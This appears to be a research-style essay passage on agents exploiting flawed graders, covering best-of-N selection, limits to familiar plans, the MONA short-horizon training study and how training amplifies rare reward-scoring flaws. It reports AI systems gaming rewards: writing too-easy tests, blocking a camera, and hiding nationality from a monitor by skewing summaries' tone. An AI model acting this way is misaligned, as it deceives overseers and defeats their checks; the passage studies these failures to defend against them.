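The argument requires that the available plans include one that fools the grader, that the agent can find it, and that it scores higher than the best honest plan. Best-of-N meets the second condition only for errors that the language model makes fairly often, because the model generates its samples without using any knowledge of the grader. The third condition can fail if the grader has a maximum score, since honest plans may tie with misleading ones. But if 1,000 honest plans and 9,000 misleading ones all get the maximum, an agent that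 picks among them at random will choose an honest one only 10% of the time.

One possible defence is to improve the grader along with the actor. Checking a plan is often easier than devising one, and the grader needs to be right only about the plans the actor can find. The grader could also examine the actor's reasoning. If a plan involves running a program, the reasoning may show why the actor chose that program, which might be hard to tell from the code.

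This defence works only while the grader keeps up with the actor. Checking a proposal may stop being easier than devising one when the actor selects proposals for their ability to mislead that particular grader. The KataGo tests are a discouraging precedent because training against known attacks left the program open to new ones. Building the actor and the grader from the same model would help them improve together, but they might then share blind spots. The actor's search could still find proposals with flaws that neither can detect, even though the actor wouldn't be exploiting those flaws on purpose.

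Designers could instead limit the agent to familiar plans, meaning those similar to plans whose results they have seen. Hallak's penalty for unfamiliar Atari actions and the quantilizer both limit search in roughly this way. This protects against evaluator errors as long as the plans are familiar in their effects as well as their wording. But it also excludes new plans that are better than anything people have tried, and finding those may be the main reason to build a powerful planner. Considering fewer plans does not give the same protection, because three plans that a powerful process has already tuned for high ratings may be more misleading than 1,000 ordinary ones.

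A more basic objection is that any agent that plans has to evaluate its options somehow. Suppose the designers drop the grader and train the hospital agent to care about waiting times directly, but measure those times from computer records. The agent may learn to care about the recorded times instead. It would then plan effectively to shorten them, perhaps by registering patients later, without having to fool anyone.

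This objection refutes the idea that removing the grader solves the problem, but it doesn't show that the two designs are equally risky. An agent that cares about roughly the right thing has a reason to find and correct its own overestimates, while an agent that wants high scores has a reason to preserve them. It remains unclear how to train the first kind of agent without a grader whose errors it would learn.

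### Training with a shorter horizon

Many ways of misleading an evaluator take several steps, with an early action making a later reward possible. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent still learns such strategies if training considers only one step at a time. The experiments used reinforcement learning, which changes a model's parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely, so they tested the effects of training rather than of search at the time of use.

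Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps the overseer expects to be useful.

In one experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not how much of the problem the tests covered. The test reward had a tenth of the weight of the code reward. These invented scores show how the two training methods differ.

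| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Total used by ordinary training | Reward for tests used by MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Correct but too easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because they make the next step easier, while MONA gives the model no reason to prefer them. In the experiment, ordinary training produced simple tests and high measured rewards, but code that did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA produced lower measured rewards but better code. Both methods used the same feedback, and the model tried the multi-step trick during training with each. However, the starting point was artificial because the model was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

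In a second experiment, the same language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its performance.

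The monitor seems to have mattered little here, even though this looks like a model learning to evade it. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the reward so that it favored mentioning nationality, the ordinary model still hid nationality. They think the model already tended to leave it out before training.

The third experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent on a small grid earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The intended solution, pushing in one box, would earn 0.90 if it took 10 steps. Blocking the camera and pushing in both would earn 1.70 if it took 30 steps. With accurate predictions from the overseer, the one-step agent did what the designers wanted, while agents with long horizons blocked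 the camera. When the researchers added noise to the predictions, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

Searching to the end of the game would remove the failures in game trees, but it would not remove this one. In the grid, an agent that searches to the end correctly works out that blocking the camera earns more reward. The reward itself is wrong, so better foresight leads the agent away from what its designers wanted.

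A shorter horizon doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid a trick, because it may take the first step for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues also give an artificial example in which looking one step ahead earns 91 points and looking two steps ahead earns −91, so looking further ahead doesn't always improve performance.

The overseer also has to predict how useful a step will be without seeing its results. When the researchers instead based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a separate, unchanging copy of the model, the agent learned to pass nationality to that copy through the tone of its summary. MONA's requirement rules out some common ways of scoring steps automatically. For example, Snell's process reward model would not meet it, because the model learned from the results of continuing each solution. That may matter less when the results come from a reliable answer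 key.

MONA's main drawback is that an agent cannot learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. They prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if optimization is perfect and approval is based on the value of following the expert's behaviour. However, agents trained with MONA usually get less measured reward than those trained ordinarily, and Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing code that returns the expected answer to each test.

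The researchers built all three tasks to contain a multi-step trick, and the two with language models had only two steps. The tasks are good evidence that the horizon can cause the problem but provide little evidence of how often it does in practice. In another task, where two agents bid in a series of auctions, ordinary training didn't produce the stable cooperation the researchers had expected, so they couldn't tell whether MONA would have prevented it.

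### When the reward shapes the model

Many language models now learn to reason through training with rewards and may write a single answer without a separate search. In that case, the selection has already happened during training, and its effects remain in the model's parameters. Training can turn a rare mistake that scores well into one that appears in the first draft of every new answer.

Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains a flaw that always gets the highest score, and each round of training doubles the odds of the flaw. The last column shows how many of the original model's drafts best-of-N would have to compare to return a flawed draft as often as the trained model does.

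| Rounds of training | Single drafts with the flaw | Equivalent N in best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 32 |
| 10 | 9% | 975 |
| 15 | 77% | 14,500 |
| 20 | 99% | 46,600 |

Real training won't follow this neat pattern, but counting the drafts a model writes for one question can badly understate the selection behind them.

The numerical results on search therefore don't necessarily apply to training. The limits on best-of-N and quantilizers assume a fixed language model, and training changes that model. Gao's group also trained models against its reward models and needed a different formula from the one for best-of-N. Training has no direct counterpart to beam search discarding every viable prefix, because it changes the likelihood of answers without pruning a tree. Training can also fix errors if it includes true results, as AlphaZero's does.

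Training with a grader does not necessarily produce an agent that aims for high grades. A model might simply learn a habit that earned rewards, such as writing long answers, without planning to influence anyone's judgement. The argument about actors and graders concerns how a finished agent chooses its plans, so applying it to a trained model requires evidence about how that model makes decisions. MONA, by contrast, changes what training rewards. It removes a reward for multi-step tricks, but Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model could still pursue them for reasons it acquired elsewhere.

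If a developer trains a language model against a reward model and then uses the same reward model for best-of-N, the search starts with drafts that training has already pushed toward the reward model's errors. The reward model's accuracy on drafts from the untrained model may be a poor guide to its accuracy on these drafts. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model that supplies its training signal than one whose output is largely independent of what the system is optimizing for. That is a reason to keep at least one evaluator out of training and use it only to check the results.
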